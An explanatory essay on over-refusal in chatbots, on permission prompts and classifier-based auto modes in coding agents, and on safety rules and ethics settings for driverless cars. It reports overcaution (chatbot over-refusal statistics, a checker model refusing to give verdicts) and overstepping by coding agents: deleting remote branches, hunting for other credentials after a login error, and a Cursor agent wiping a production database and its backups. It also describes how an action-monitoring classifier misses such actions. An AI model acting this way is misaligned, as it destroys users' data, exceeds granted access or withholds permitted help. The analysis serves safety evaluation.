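In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had made ChatGPT restrictive out of concern for users' mental health and would now relax the limits in most cases. Comparing successive models can't isolate the effect of relaxing the limits, because the models also differ in training and ability.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra handled harmful requests safely more often than GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 did and was also more helpful on legitimate ones. OpenAI calls this a Pareto improvement, a gain on one measure without a loss on the other. If the result holds in ordinary use, the trade-off between safety and helpfulness has improved.

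The safety tests somewhat favour the new model, though. OpenAI built them from difficult conversations that its existing models had handled badly, so the older models were bound to score poorly, as were the models whose refusals were used to select OR-Bench's hard subset. The company also ran the tests without its additional safeguards, so they would miss false alarms from a classifier.

OpenAI has also stopped using the same refusal boundary for every user. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that the company trained Astra to refuse a wider range of ambiguous requests from users it has flagged as potentially high-risk. This is reasonable because the same question is more likely to be dangerous when it comes from a flagged user. However, a researcher flagged by mistake will be refused more often than a colleague who asks the same thing.

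### Training on reasons instead of refusals

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, traced some over-refusal to the standard apology that opens most training examples, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." An explanation of why the request is dangerous usually follows. Because the apology is nearly identical every time, a model can learn to produce it in response to a few alarming words. Predicting the explanation takes more attention to what the person is asking, because it varies with the request.

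Researchers trained versions of four small models on the same 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 safety requests, changing only the responses to the safety requests. Some versions were trained on responses with an apology and an explanation, and others on the explanation alone. A model trained on explanations alone still withheld help with harmful requests. When asked how to blow up a house, it replied that doing so is illegal and dangerous. When asked how to blow up a balloon, it gave instructions, while the version trained with apologies refused.

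| Model and training | Harmless XSTest questions answered | Harmful requests answered, AdvBench | Harmful requests answered, MaliciousInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, apology and explanation | 39% | 2% | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, explanation only | 71% | 2% | 6% |
| Mistral 7B, apology and explanation | 49% | 1% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B, explanation only | 75% | 4% | 6% |

AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct are two collections of harmful requests. On MaliciousInstruct, Llama's false refusals fell by 32 points and its harmful answers rose by 4, which raises J from 0.37 to 0.65. The models therefore became much better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, but also somewhat more willing to answer harmful ones. Kim and Kim describe safety as comparable, which is fair for most of their results but generous for a rise in harmful answers from 0% to 6%. On four tests designed to get past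 a model's safety training, the explanation-only versions did about as well as the others.

The details support their account of the cause. Llama answered 60% of the harmless XSTest questions when the apology came at the end of the response, up from 39% when it came at the beginning. Explanations that named the particular danger worked better than general ones. They raised the share answered to 80%, and the rates of harmful answers on the two collections were 4% and 5%. But these were small models with little safety training, so a developer would have to repeat the experiment on a large one before relying on the result.

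### What refusal counts leave out

A refusal count scores a slightly rude joke and a usable weapon design as the same failure, so Yuan and colleagues graded how harmful the unsafe answers were. On biology prompts, 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers posed moderate or high harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's. If both models had given the same number of unsafe answers, GPT-5 would have given about a third as many at that level of harm, and a simple failure rate would not have shown the difference.

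Refusal counts also miss partial answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused only 17% of RefusalBench's dual-use tasks, but it fully complied with just 16.2%. In 64.3% of cases, it helped with part of the task and left something out. Weidener and colleagues found partial help in nine of 18 leading models. A partial answer may be what safe-completion training aims for, or it may include the dangerous part with a warning attached, so someone has to read the answers to tell which.

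The grader can also be wrong. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5's low score of 0.868 on hateful content came from requests to translate offensive text, which its policy allows. Correct answers had been marked as failures, and training the model to avoid them would have increased over-refusal. Often there is no agreed correct answer. *Say No Too Often*, a survey of the field by Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), points out that the line between benign and harmful is often unclear, and that the same over-refusal rate can leave users with very different experiences. For example, a curt refusal of an urgent medical question does more damage than a polite refusal to write a limerick.

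Fixed tests also become less useful over time, as XSTest did, because models improve and test questions end up in training data. OpenAI replaced its standard safety tests for the same reason. In *Dynamic Evaluation for Oversensitivity in LLMs*, Pu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) generate new harmless prompts that target each model's weaknesses, and have collected 450,000 samples from 25 models. This keeps the test difficult, but if each model gets different prompts, differences in refusal rates may come from the prompts rather than the models.

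## Permission prompts in coding agents

A coding agent is a language model that reads and edits a project's files and runs commands to finish a task. Chatbots hold back by refusing, but a coding agent more often shows the user a permission prompt, which displays the proposed command and waits for approval. Asking about a harmless command is overcautious because it interrupts the user needlessly and stops the work until someone answers.

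Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask permission before every file change and shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system). Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes those settings as "purposefully conservative" and says they meant nobody could start a large task and walk away. Anthropic has since replaced most of the prompts with an automatic check and published error rates for both the check and the people who used to approve actions themselves.

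### Approval fatigue

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic attributes this to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve.

Attentive users can also have a high approval rate. If 999 commands in 1,000 are harmless, someone who reads every one carefully will approve 99.9% of them. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting a task but only 3% of individual commands, which is stronger evidence of inattention, although a plan also contains more to disagree with.

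Many users avoid the prompts. In June 2026, about half of those who ran Claude Code in a terminal had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report that a sizable minority of OpenAI staff who used Codex, the company's coding agent, had approved in advance every command beginning with "python". Such a rule removes most of the protection the prompts provide, because Python can run any program.

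The cautious default made some agents more assertive. Users who couldn't stand permission prompts for everything switched to a setting with almost none, because there were few options in between.

### Overeager actions

An overeager action is a step an agent takes to finish its task that the user did not authorise. Anthropic keeps an internal log of such incidents. In one, a user asked Claude to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on a project, and copies may exist both on the user's machine and on a server shared with colleagues. The agent listed the branches on the server, selected some by a pattern in their names and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the local copies.

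In another case, the agent hit a login error partway through a task. It began searching configuration files for other access tokens (which work like passwords) instead of asking for help. Those tokens could have been meant for a different job.

In both cases the agent understood the goal and was working towards it. Anthropic distinguishes this overeager behaviour from an honest mistake, such as assuming a shared resource is a test copy. Overeager actions are hard to detect because they look like good problem-solving. An agent that never took initiative, however, would be of little use on a long task.

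One of the best-documented losses happened in April 2026 at the startup PocketOS. An agent using Anthropic's Claude Opus model in the coding tool Cursor was doing a routine task when it found a credential in the code. *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026) reports that the agent used the credential to reach the live production database and deleted it in nine seconds. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026) gives the same time. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites an account by Jer Crane of PocketOS and notes that the agent ran the command without a confirmation prompt. The agent also destroyed the backups, which were stored alongside the database.

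A permission prompt might have saved the database if somebody had read it. A credential without delete permission would have saved it regardless, and a backup kept elsewhere would have made the loss much less serious. These precautions reduce the harm from actions that nobody catches, and they don't interrupt anyone.

### How auto mode decides

Auto mode, Anthropic's replacement for the prompts, sends risky actions to a classifier, a separate language model that allows or blocks them. Most actions never reach the classifier. Claude Code allows file reads because they can't change anything, and edits inside the project folder because programmers can undo them using their record of earlier versions. Shell commands, web requests and changes outside the folder go to the classifier.

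The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations and the results of earlier commands because it found that including them made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions. The classifier's instructions are to treat anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise.

It reviews each action in up to two stages. The first is a quick yes-or-no decision, with an instruction to err on the side of blocking. If the first stage flags the action, the second considers the same information but reasons step by step before deciding. When the second stage blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually finds a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

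Anthropic tested the system on 10,000 actions from its employees' ordinary work and on 52 real overeager actions.

| System | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The false-alarm rate is fairly precise because the sample is large, but the 17% miss rate is based on nine misses out of 52 actions, which gives a 95% confidence interval from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic found the 52 actions because an employee rejected them at the time or somebody flagged them later, so the test leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed.

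The second stage can only release actions that the first has flagged, so it can reduce false alarms but cannot reduce misses. Based on the figures in the table, it releases about 95% of the harmless actions that the first stage flagged and about 11% of the overeager ones. If it released flagged actions at random, the two shares would be equal. The extra reasoning makes the system better at telling harmless actions from dangerous ones, but when Anthropic adds it, users still get more misses in exchange for fewer false alarms.

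In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as permission. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a set of changes awaiting review). The classifier might treat this as permission to force-push, which overwrites the history stored on the server, even though the user never mentioned overwriting anything. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no change that did more good than harm.

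### The price of fewer blocks

Suppose that one action in 1,000 is dangerous and that the classifier reviews 100,000 actions. Then 100 are dangerous and 99,900 are harmless.

| System | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | about 8,490 | 6.6 |
| Both stages | about 400 | 17 |
| Effect of the second stage | about 8,090 fewer | about 10 more |

The second stage avoids roughly 780 needless blocks for each additional dangerous action it lets through. This is worthwhile if the average dangerous action does less harm than 780 needless blocks. If each needless block wastes 30 seconds while the agent tries something else, 780 of them waste six and a half hours. Deleting a branch that a colleague can restore in ten minutes does much less harm than that, while losing a production database and its backups does far more.

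The ratio is uncertain because it is based on only about five extra misses by the second stage, out of 52 test cases. The true number of extra misses could plausibly be from about 4 to 21 per 100 dangerous actions, which would put the ratio between about 390 and 1,900 to one, or three to 16 hours of wasted time.

Whether the second stage is worth using also depends on how often actions are dangerous. For someone administering live servers, perhaps one action in 100 is dangerous, and the second stage then avoids only about 77 needless blocks for each additional dangerous action it lets through. At 30 seconds per block, that saves less than 40 minutes. Each mistake on a live server is also likely to do more harm, so the same classifier can be worth using on a hobby project but not on a company's servers.

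Needless blocks do more damage as they accumulate, which favours the second stage. With an 8.5% false-alarm rate, a session would reach the limit of 20 blocks after about 235 harmless actions, compared with about 5,000 at 0.4%. Once it reached the limit, the prompts would return, and users would go back to approving them by habit or switching them off.

Anthropic says that whether a 17% miss rate is acceptable depends on what would otherwise protect the user. Auto mode is a large improvement for someone who has turned off every check, but Anthropic calls it "arguably a regression" for someone who reads each command carefully, and advises against relying on it for high-stakes infrastructure. The case for making it the default therefore depends on how carefully people read commands.

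### Testing people against the classifier

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and had them work on coding tasks with Claude Code. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. Testers knew they were taking part in a study but not which behaviour it measured.

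People rejected the dangerous command in 143 of the 1,053 sessions, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. People caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the rate for auto mode's classifier did not change. This decline resembles the lapse in attention of the operator in Uber's test car in Tempe, which happened because the car so seldom needed the operator's attention.

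Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers rejected only six that auto mode allowed. Together, the two checks would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. Adding a tired human reviewer to the classifier stops almost no additional commands, at least when they are this obviously dangerous.

The study has serious limits. Anthropic designed it and had an interest in the result because it sells the product. Anthropic also chose which commands counted as dangerous, and its choices may match the rules it wrote for the classifier. The testers worked in a practice environment, where an approved command couldn't destroy anything of theirs, and they may have cared mostly about finishing. Developers working on their own code have more reason to read the prompts. On the other hand, people who know someone is evaluating them often take more care than usual.

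These limits could explain part of the difference, but probably not all of it. If developers with something to lose caught three times as many dangerous commands, they would still catch only about 41%, less than half of the classifier's rate. An expert working on a critical system might do much better, so the average is a poor guide to the most dangerous work.

Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers rejected harmless commands. Real users reject only 3% of all prompts, so the share of harmless commands they reject can't be much above 3%. The classifier blocks 0.4% of harmless commands, so it probably misses fewer harmful commands and blocks fewer harmless ones than a typical user does. The comparison is rough because it combines figures from testers and real users, and a user may reject a harmless command because it is the wrong one.

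### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also examined real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session on how much harm the agent did and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Harm at level 7 out of 10 was comparable to deleting rows from a production database.

Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm at level 7 or above that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The difference persisted at every severity level Anthropic checked.

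Unlike the study with paid testers, this comparison involves work with real consequences. But users chose their own mode, and some choose manual approval because the work is dangerous. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article on Anthropic's site, quotes Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the software company Gusto, who uses auto mode for most tasks but checks each action by hand when working on production systems. If many people do the same, manual sessions will include more chances to damage a production database, and auto mode will look safer than it is.

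The percentages also depend on how many sessions the safety systems flagged. Suppose there were 100,000 sessions in each mode, and the systems flagged 1,000 in manual mode and 3,000 in auto mode. If 6.3% of the flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of the flagged auto sessions were harmful, that would be 63 harmful sessions in manual mode and 72 in auto mode, slightly more overall. Auto mode sessions might well be flagged more often, since they tend to run longer. Anthropic hasn't published the counts that would rule this out.

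A better test would randomly assign half of new users to each mode and count serious harms per completed task. It would also have to count tasks that people abandoned or finished late because of the prompts.

### Auto mode becomes the default

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and small-team plans. Enterprise customers and those using Claude through cloud providers had more time to review the change. According to *Claude code 新手篇 8.5* (timwei, 2026), a Chinese-language guide for beginners, an update on 25 September extended the default to every plan. In late October, Anthropic began making auto mode the default in most of its other Claude apps.

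Users can still choose manual approval, and a company's administrators can turn auto mode off. People who had already set a different default kept it, although Claude Code may prompt them once to switch. Anthropic's current documentation lists some exceptions. For example, organisations that use its health-data privacy settings still start in manual mode.

The guide gives an everyday example of how the new default works. Its author asked Claude to upload an article to GitHub, and the upload failed. Claude suspected the computer had used the wrong account and tried to look through the stored passwords. Auto mode blocked this, so Claude gave the author two commands to run instead. The author still had to step in, but only once, at the point where it mattered.

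Vorwerck reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. Anthropic also says that its team and enterprise customers who adopted auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests. People who use coding agents heavily have more reason to adopt auto mode, so it may not have caused the difference.

At Gusto, about 10% of sessions since mid-May 2026 have included at least one block. Anthropic presents this as evidence that the classifier is doing useful work without slowing legitimate tasks. But false alarms alone could produce the same figure. If the classifier blocks 0.4% of harmless actions and reviews 26 of them in a session, the probability of at least one needless block is

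1 − 0.996^26 ≈ 10%.

To show that the blocks were useful, Gusto would have to check what the agent had been about to do.

The default matters because many people never change it. Users previously had to choose to let Claude act without asking, but now they have to switch out of auto mode if they want it to ask first. Although Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, sessions on those systems also start in auto mode, so the user has to recognise that the work is unusually dangerous and switch.

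Some companies add their own limits to the default. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, told Vorwerck that he uses auto mode for all the code he writes but switches to manual when Claude reviews a colleague's work. Engineers at Nuro also prohibit the most destructive commands in their settings, which blocks them in every mode. At Garner Health, Evan Magnussen set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. The companies know which mistakes would hurt them most, and Anthropic doesn't.

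### Comparable settings in other agents

Codex handles most permission decisions with a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer where the agent can work freely but can't affect anything outside. Only actions that would cross the sandbox's boundary need approval. In April 2026, OpenAI introduced Auto-review, in which a second agent approves or rejects those actions in place of the user.

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and rejected seven. After four of the rejections, the agent found a safer way to continue, so the user had to answer three prompts instead of 720. OpenAI's claim that Codex stops about 200 times less often comes from this comparison.

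OpenAI's Auto-review approved 99.1% of the boundary-crossing actions in a sample of real use and rejected 90.3% of artificial overeager ones. Its 9.7% miss rate is lower than Claude Code's 17%, but the two figures aren't comparable because OpenAI used artificial cases and Anthropic used real ones. OpenAI also used users' approvals as the standard for what Auto-review should allow. If people approve commands without reading them, agreement with their choices is weak evidence that the commands were harmless.

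OpenAI's documentation advises users who get too many needless reviews to adjust the sandbox before teaching the reviewer to approve more. If a project needs to write to one extra folder, for example, the user can add that folder to the sandbox. This removes a class of reviews without making the reviewer less strict about anything else.

Cursor's Run Mode setting determines whether commands run automatically or wait for approval. A support reply in *128 Gigs of data deleted in a flash*, a thread on the company's forum, explains this to a user who asked whether they had authorised the deletion of their data. Users may not remember, or may never have understood, which setting they chose.

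Qu and colleagues compared four coding agents on 500 harmless tasks that gave the agent a chance to do too much. OpenHands stops to ask whether to continue. The other three, Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, ran with more permissive settings and without a classifier like auto mode's. With the three language models that all four products could use, OpenHands took overeager actions in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs, compared with 5.4% to 27.7% for the others. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 did so in 1.1% of runs in OpenHands and 27.7% in Claude Code, so the product a model runs in can affect the rate of overeager actions more than the choice of model does.

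OpenHands also completed 75% of its tasks, slightly more than the others, but Qu and colleagues excluded the OpenHands runs that ran out of time. Some of those runs may have failed because the agent stopped to ask too often, a problem that a permissive setting avoids. The completion rate is therefore weak evidence that asking did no harm.

### Telling the agent what it may touch

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) found that auto mode made far more errors of both kinds on deliberately ambiguous tasks than Anthropic had reported for ordinary work. A later experiment on the same tasks suggests that much of the difficulty comes from the requests. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on 128 tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting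 old files. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete outdated files from a set of experiments but didn't say whose files. The answer key allowed deleting only the user's own files, but the agent proposed deleting a colleague's and the checker approved it.

Of the 143 actions that went beyond the answer key, 132 broke a rule that was not in the user's request or anything the agent had read. The checkers could not have known those rules, but they could have blocked the actions or asked. The team then added a sentence to each request saying what the agent was allowed to change, and gave the checkers the same actions again.

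| Coding agent | Out-of-scope actions approved, original request | With scope stated | Authorised actions blocked, original request | With scope stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both errors fell for all three products on the same actions, so the added sentence improved the checkers' trade-off between them instead of reducing one by increasing the other. The samples are small (24 out-of-scope actions for Claude Code), but most of the differences are too large to be due to chance.

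Using a stronger model as the checker didn't have this effect. It didn't reduce misses for Codex or Qwen Code. For Claude Code, misses fell from 10 of the 24 to one, but only because the stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, refused to give a verdict whenever an action reached the second stage. Claude Code blocks an action when it gets no verdict, so these refusals also raised needless blocks on another set of 224 authorised actions from 23 to 134.

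Stating the scope also changed what the agents tried to do. When Yang and colleagues reran all the tasks with the added sentence, none of the three agents proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs. Claude Code left the files and jobs in the correct final state in 94% of tasks, up from 25%.

The team wrote the statements from the answer key, so these results show the effect that complete and correct statements can have. Real users often don't know in advance which files an agent will come across, and the experiment didn't test partial or mistaken statements. Writing a statement also takes effort, and Yang and colleagues didn't measure how often an agent would have to ask for missing details.

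Asking one question about scope at the start would still interrupt users much less than asking a hundred about individual commands, and they would probably read it more carefully. They already reject 39% of Claude's plans, so if a plan listed what the agent intended to change or delete, users could decide on those actions while they were still reading.

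## Two proposals for fixing the setting in advance

Stating the scope of a task beforehand reduced both kinds of error in coding agents. Two proposals published in 2017 would also settle part of a driverless car's behaviour before it enters traffic. Engineers at Mobileye, then a division of Intel, wanted regulators to set what a car may assume about other road users, so that anyone could calculate how much room it must leave. Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller wanted the state to impose one ethical rule on every car for crashes in which someone is certain to be hurt.

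### A safe gap from stated assumptions

In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) point out that a car in the middle lane of a busy motorway can't stop the cars around it from hitting it, and could rule out such crashes only by staying parked. So they aim for a car that never causes a crash, as long as other people behave within reasonable limits. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), expresses the duty of care mathematically. It has five rules: don't hit anyone from behind, don't cut in recklessly, don't take right of way that others haven't given, be careful where visibility is limited, and avoid any crash you can avoid without causing another.

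For the rule about hitting someone from behind, they calculate the shortest safe gap between two cars in the same lane:

d_min = v_r × ρ + ½ × a_max,accel × ρ² + (v_r + ρ × a_max,accel)² / (2 × a_min,brake) − v_f² / (2 × a_max,brake)

If the result is negative, the safe gap is zero.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example value |
|---|---|---|
| v_r | Speed of the rear car | 20 m/s (45 mph) |
| v_f | Speed of the front car | 20 m/s |
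| ρ | Time before the rear car responds to the front car's braking | 0.5 s |
| a_max,accel | Hardest the rear car might accelerate during that time | 2 m/s² |
| a_min,brake | Least the rear car will brake afterwards | 4 m/s² |
| a_max,brake | Hardest the front car will brake | 8 m/s² |

The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it responds, and the third gives its braking distance. The last term subtracts the distance the front car travels while stopping. With the example values,

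d_min = 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 ≈ 40 metres.

Assuming the rear car will brake at 6 m/s² instead of 4 reduces its calculated braking distance from 55.1 to 36.75 metres and nearly halves the safe gap, to 22 metres.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car will never hit the car in front if it starts at a safe distance and brakes by at least a_min,brake whenever the gap becomes too short. The proof assumes that the front car never brakes harder than a_max,brake. A designer could make that assumption safer by setting a_max,brake very high, but the following car would then keep a very long gap. With no limit, it would treat every moving car ahead as stationary.

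The next table adds the effect on traffic, assuming that every car is five metres long and keeps exactly the minimum gap at 20 m/s.

| Rear car's braking | Front car's braking | Safe gap | Cars per lane per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 40 m | 1,590 |
| 6 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 22 m | 2,670 |
| 4 m/s² | 9 m/s² | 43 m | 1,500 |
| 4 m/s² | No limit | 65 m | 1,020 |

These values therefore set an operating point. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge the trade-off and argue that regulators should choose reasonable values, because the values determine what every driver may assume about everyone else.

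### Who chooses the values, and on what evidence

In the model, shortening the gap from 40 metres to 22 is just as safe if the rear car can brake at 6 m/s². But if a wet road limits it to 4 m/s² and the front car brakes at 8 m/s², a 22-metre gap would let the rear car hit the front one at about 12 m/s (27 mph).

A manufacturer can test its own car's brakes but not those of the car in front. In police tests in Tempe, Uber's Volvo braked at an average of about 9 m/s², harder than the 8 m/s² in the example. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019), which Koopman co-wrote, finds that varying road and braking conditions make it hard to guarantee safety without restricting the car too much. A car with a single fixed value must keep either a longer gap than it needs on dry roads or a shorter one than it needs on wet roads.

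Another source of evidence is how people drive. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) chose a braking value of 6 m/s² so that the RSS gap would roughly match a German rule of thumb, which sets the gap in metres at half the speed in kilometres per hour. At 100 km/h, the rule gives 50 metres and the study's values give about 48. This is a sensible way to get a gap that drivers will recognise, but because the braking value was chosen to fit the gap, it isn't independent evidence that the gap is safe.

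People also break their own rules. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) found that drivers on German roads were closer than the safe distance about 8% of the time, and that roughly a quarter of lane changes in both German and Chinese recordings left too little room for the car behind. It found many more violations than earlier work with the same data labels because it allowed for a reaction time. *Safety Perspective on Assisted Lane Changes* (2025) reports that human drivers and driver-assistance systems both changed lanes with less room than a United Nations regulation requires. A regulator that set the values to match typical driving would approve many of these gaps, while setting them to match the written rule would often make a driverless car wait where people would go.

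Some researchers would let the values change during the drive. *SafeCast* (2025) estimates acceleration and braking limits from how surrounding traffic has recently moved, and *VLM-CASE* (2026) proposes adapting the safety margin with a model that interprets images and language. Recognising a wet road can improve the trade-off curve, since the car keeps a long gap only when it needs one. Copying nearby drivers is riskier, because if they tailgate, the car may start following too closely as well. An inspector can also check one published braking value far more easily than a model that produces a new one every few seconds.

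### Tests on traffic flow and collisions

Hassanin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiency performance and safety evaluation of the responsibility-sensitive safety*, tested RSS on 6,146 recordings of cars following one another on Shanghai freeways, 223 of them near-crashes. They considered the original formula too conservative, partly because it assumes the rear car might accelerate at its maximum while still responding. They replaced that maximum with the car's latest acceleration, or zero if it was slowing down, and added a small gap for when both cars have stopped. In the worked example, a car at a steady speed would need 35 metres instead of 40, plus the standstill gap. The change reduces safety little for an automated car, because it controls its own accelerator.

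The modified version drove faster on average and left smaller gaps than the original. RSS also made at least 80% of the near-crashes less severe than they had been with human drivers. With one of the two controllers tested, the average minimum time to collision in most of the near-crashes rose from 1.65 seconds to 4.08. But the modification made acceleration less stable, so the team had to adjust the controllers too. The results therefore don't isolate the effect of the new formula.

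Chai, Zeng and colleagues (2020) instead changed when RSS intervenes. In simulations where the car ahead suddenly slowed, their version was about as safe as the original in most risky cases and kept up with traffic better. Both studies suggest that some of the original caution did not improve safety, but they don't show that a regulator could keep shortening the gap without causing crashes.

Cut-ins are harder because another driver can instantly create an unsafe gap. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) simulated 3,620 cut-ins with several driver models. The RSS model had 266 collisions, compared with 349 for a model based on UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping. Close calls differed much more, with 157 runs failing a time-to-collision test under RSS and 2,249 under the UN model. The collisions don't contradict the proof, which starts from a safe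 gap, but they show that a car can act correctly on its assumptions and still crash often when other drivers violate them.

A system that avoids collisions can also be overcautious. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) tested Autoware Universe, a driving system, in 108 cut-ins and recorded no collisions. It rated 98 of the runs "ultra-conservative" by time to collision. By gap size, only 20 of the same runs were ultra-conservative, and 18 were assertive or aggressive. A regulator who wants to limit overcaution therefore has to choose a measure as well as a limit. Zero collisions in 108 runs is also compatible with a true collision rate of nearly 3%.

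*Vision Zero* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2019), from the developers of RSS, proposes another way to reduce errors, which is to brake earlier and build up the force gradually. Ordinary emergency braking acts late and hard, so manufacturers set it to avoid false alarms and accept more misses. With gradual braking, a false alarm would cause only a mild slowdown, so the system could act on weaker evidence. Uber's one-second hold in Tempe instead delayed the brakes. Mobileye's engineers estimate that their system would prevent about 99% of front-to-rear crashes, but they base this on an assumed failure rate, not on a road trial.

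### What IEEE standardised

IEEE, an engineering association, has adopted the general approach in a technical standard. IEEE 2846, published in April 2022, lists the minimum assumptions about other road users that designers of a driverless car's safety model must consider. One question in IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022) is whether a car should allow for people jumping sideways into the road at any moment, or only for what experience makes reasonably foreseeable.

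The standard lists the kinds of behaviour designers should consider but leaves much of the choice of values to them, so two companies can follow it and still leave different gaps on the same road. A companion document, IEEE 3321, describes ways to find and check suitable values (IEEE, 2024). Companies that follow the standard would at least have to state their assumptions, which would make it easier for an outsider to challenge them. A reviewer with a list of Uber's assumptions might have noticed that its software made no allowance for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

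The standard would not have covered the software's failure to recognise Elaine Herzberg as a pedestrian, because IEEE excludes errors of perception and prediction from it. IEEE also states that following the standard does not guarantee safety.

Companies with a stake in the result also led the work. Jack Weast of Intel chaired the group for more than two years. When he stepped down in 2022, Francesca Favaro of Waymo became acting chair, with Kevin Gay of Uber as secretary (IEEE, 2022). Knowing the engineering best doesn't give such people authority to decide how much risk a cyclist should accept. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) calls the line between assertive and aggressive driving "fundamentally social", because it depends on what a particular society accepts.

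### One ethical rule for every car

Gogoll and Müller considered unavoidable crashes, in which a car can only affect who gets hurt. A personal ethics setting would let each owner choose whom the car protects. Under a mandatory ethics setting, every car would follow the same rule, which they summarise as "Minimize the harm for all people affected!"

People seem to want that rule mainly for others. In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) found that most people approved of cars that minimise deaths but would rather ride in one that protects its passengers.

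*Autonomous cars* (Pan, 2022), a set of slides on Gogoll and Müller's paper, gives their example of three people in two cars. The mandatory rule leads to one expected death, and selfish settings lead to 1.5. These figures follow if one car carries two people, the other carries one, and each car is equally likely to control who dies. Under the mandatory rule, the person travelling alone always dies. Under selfish settings, the car in control saves its own occupants, so one person dies half the time and two die the other half.

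Johanna, the driver in the example, is equally likely to be any of the three people. Her chance of dying in such a crash depends on her own setting and on everyone else's.

| | Others minimise deaths | Others protect themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Johanna minimises deaths | 33% | 67% |
| Johanna protects herself | 17% | 50% |

Her setting matters only when she is alone and her car is in control, which happens one time in six. In those cases a selfish setting saves her and kills the other two, so it lowers her risk of dying by about 17 percentage points whatever the others choose. Everyone else has the same reason to choose it, but if they all do, each person's risk is 50% instead of 33%. Gogoll and Müller conclude that only state regulation can prevent this prisoner's dilemma from leaving everyone worse off.

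### The ethical knob

Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017), in *The Ethical Knob*, would let the passenger choose the setting. Their knob has altruistic, impartial and egoistic positions, with a continuous range between them. If x is the weight on the passenger's life, the weight on a third party's life is 1 − x. The car multiplies each weight by the chance of that person's death and takes the course with the lower result.

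Suppose a passenger sets x at 0.6, swerving has a 50% chance of killing the passenger, and going straight has a 90% chance of killing a pedestrian. Swerving scores 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 and going straight scores 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, so the car takes the lower score and swerves. If the pedestrian's risk were 70%, going straight would score 0.28 and the car would go straight, although an impartial car would still swerve. At x = 0.95, the car would kill a pedestrian for certain to spare the passenger a 10% risk of death.

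Contissa and colleagues have a legal reason for preferring the knob. Many legal systems excuse a person who harms someone else to escape a danger to their own life. A passenger might have that defence, but a programmer who makes the choice in advance is in no danger and may not. They would still let each legal system limit how selfish a setting can be. They would also hold the manufacturer liable for a knob that allows illegal choices, as Lin (2014) had argued in *Here's a Terrible Idea*.

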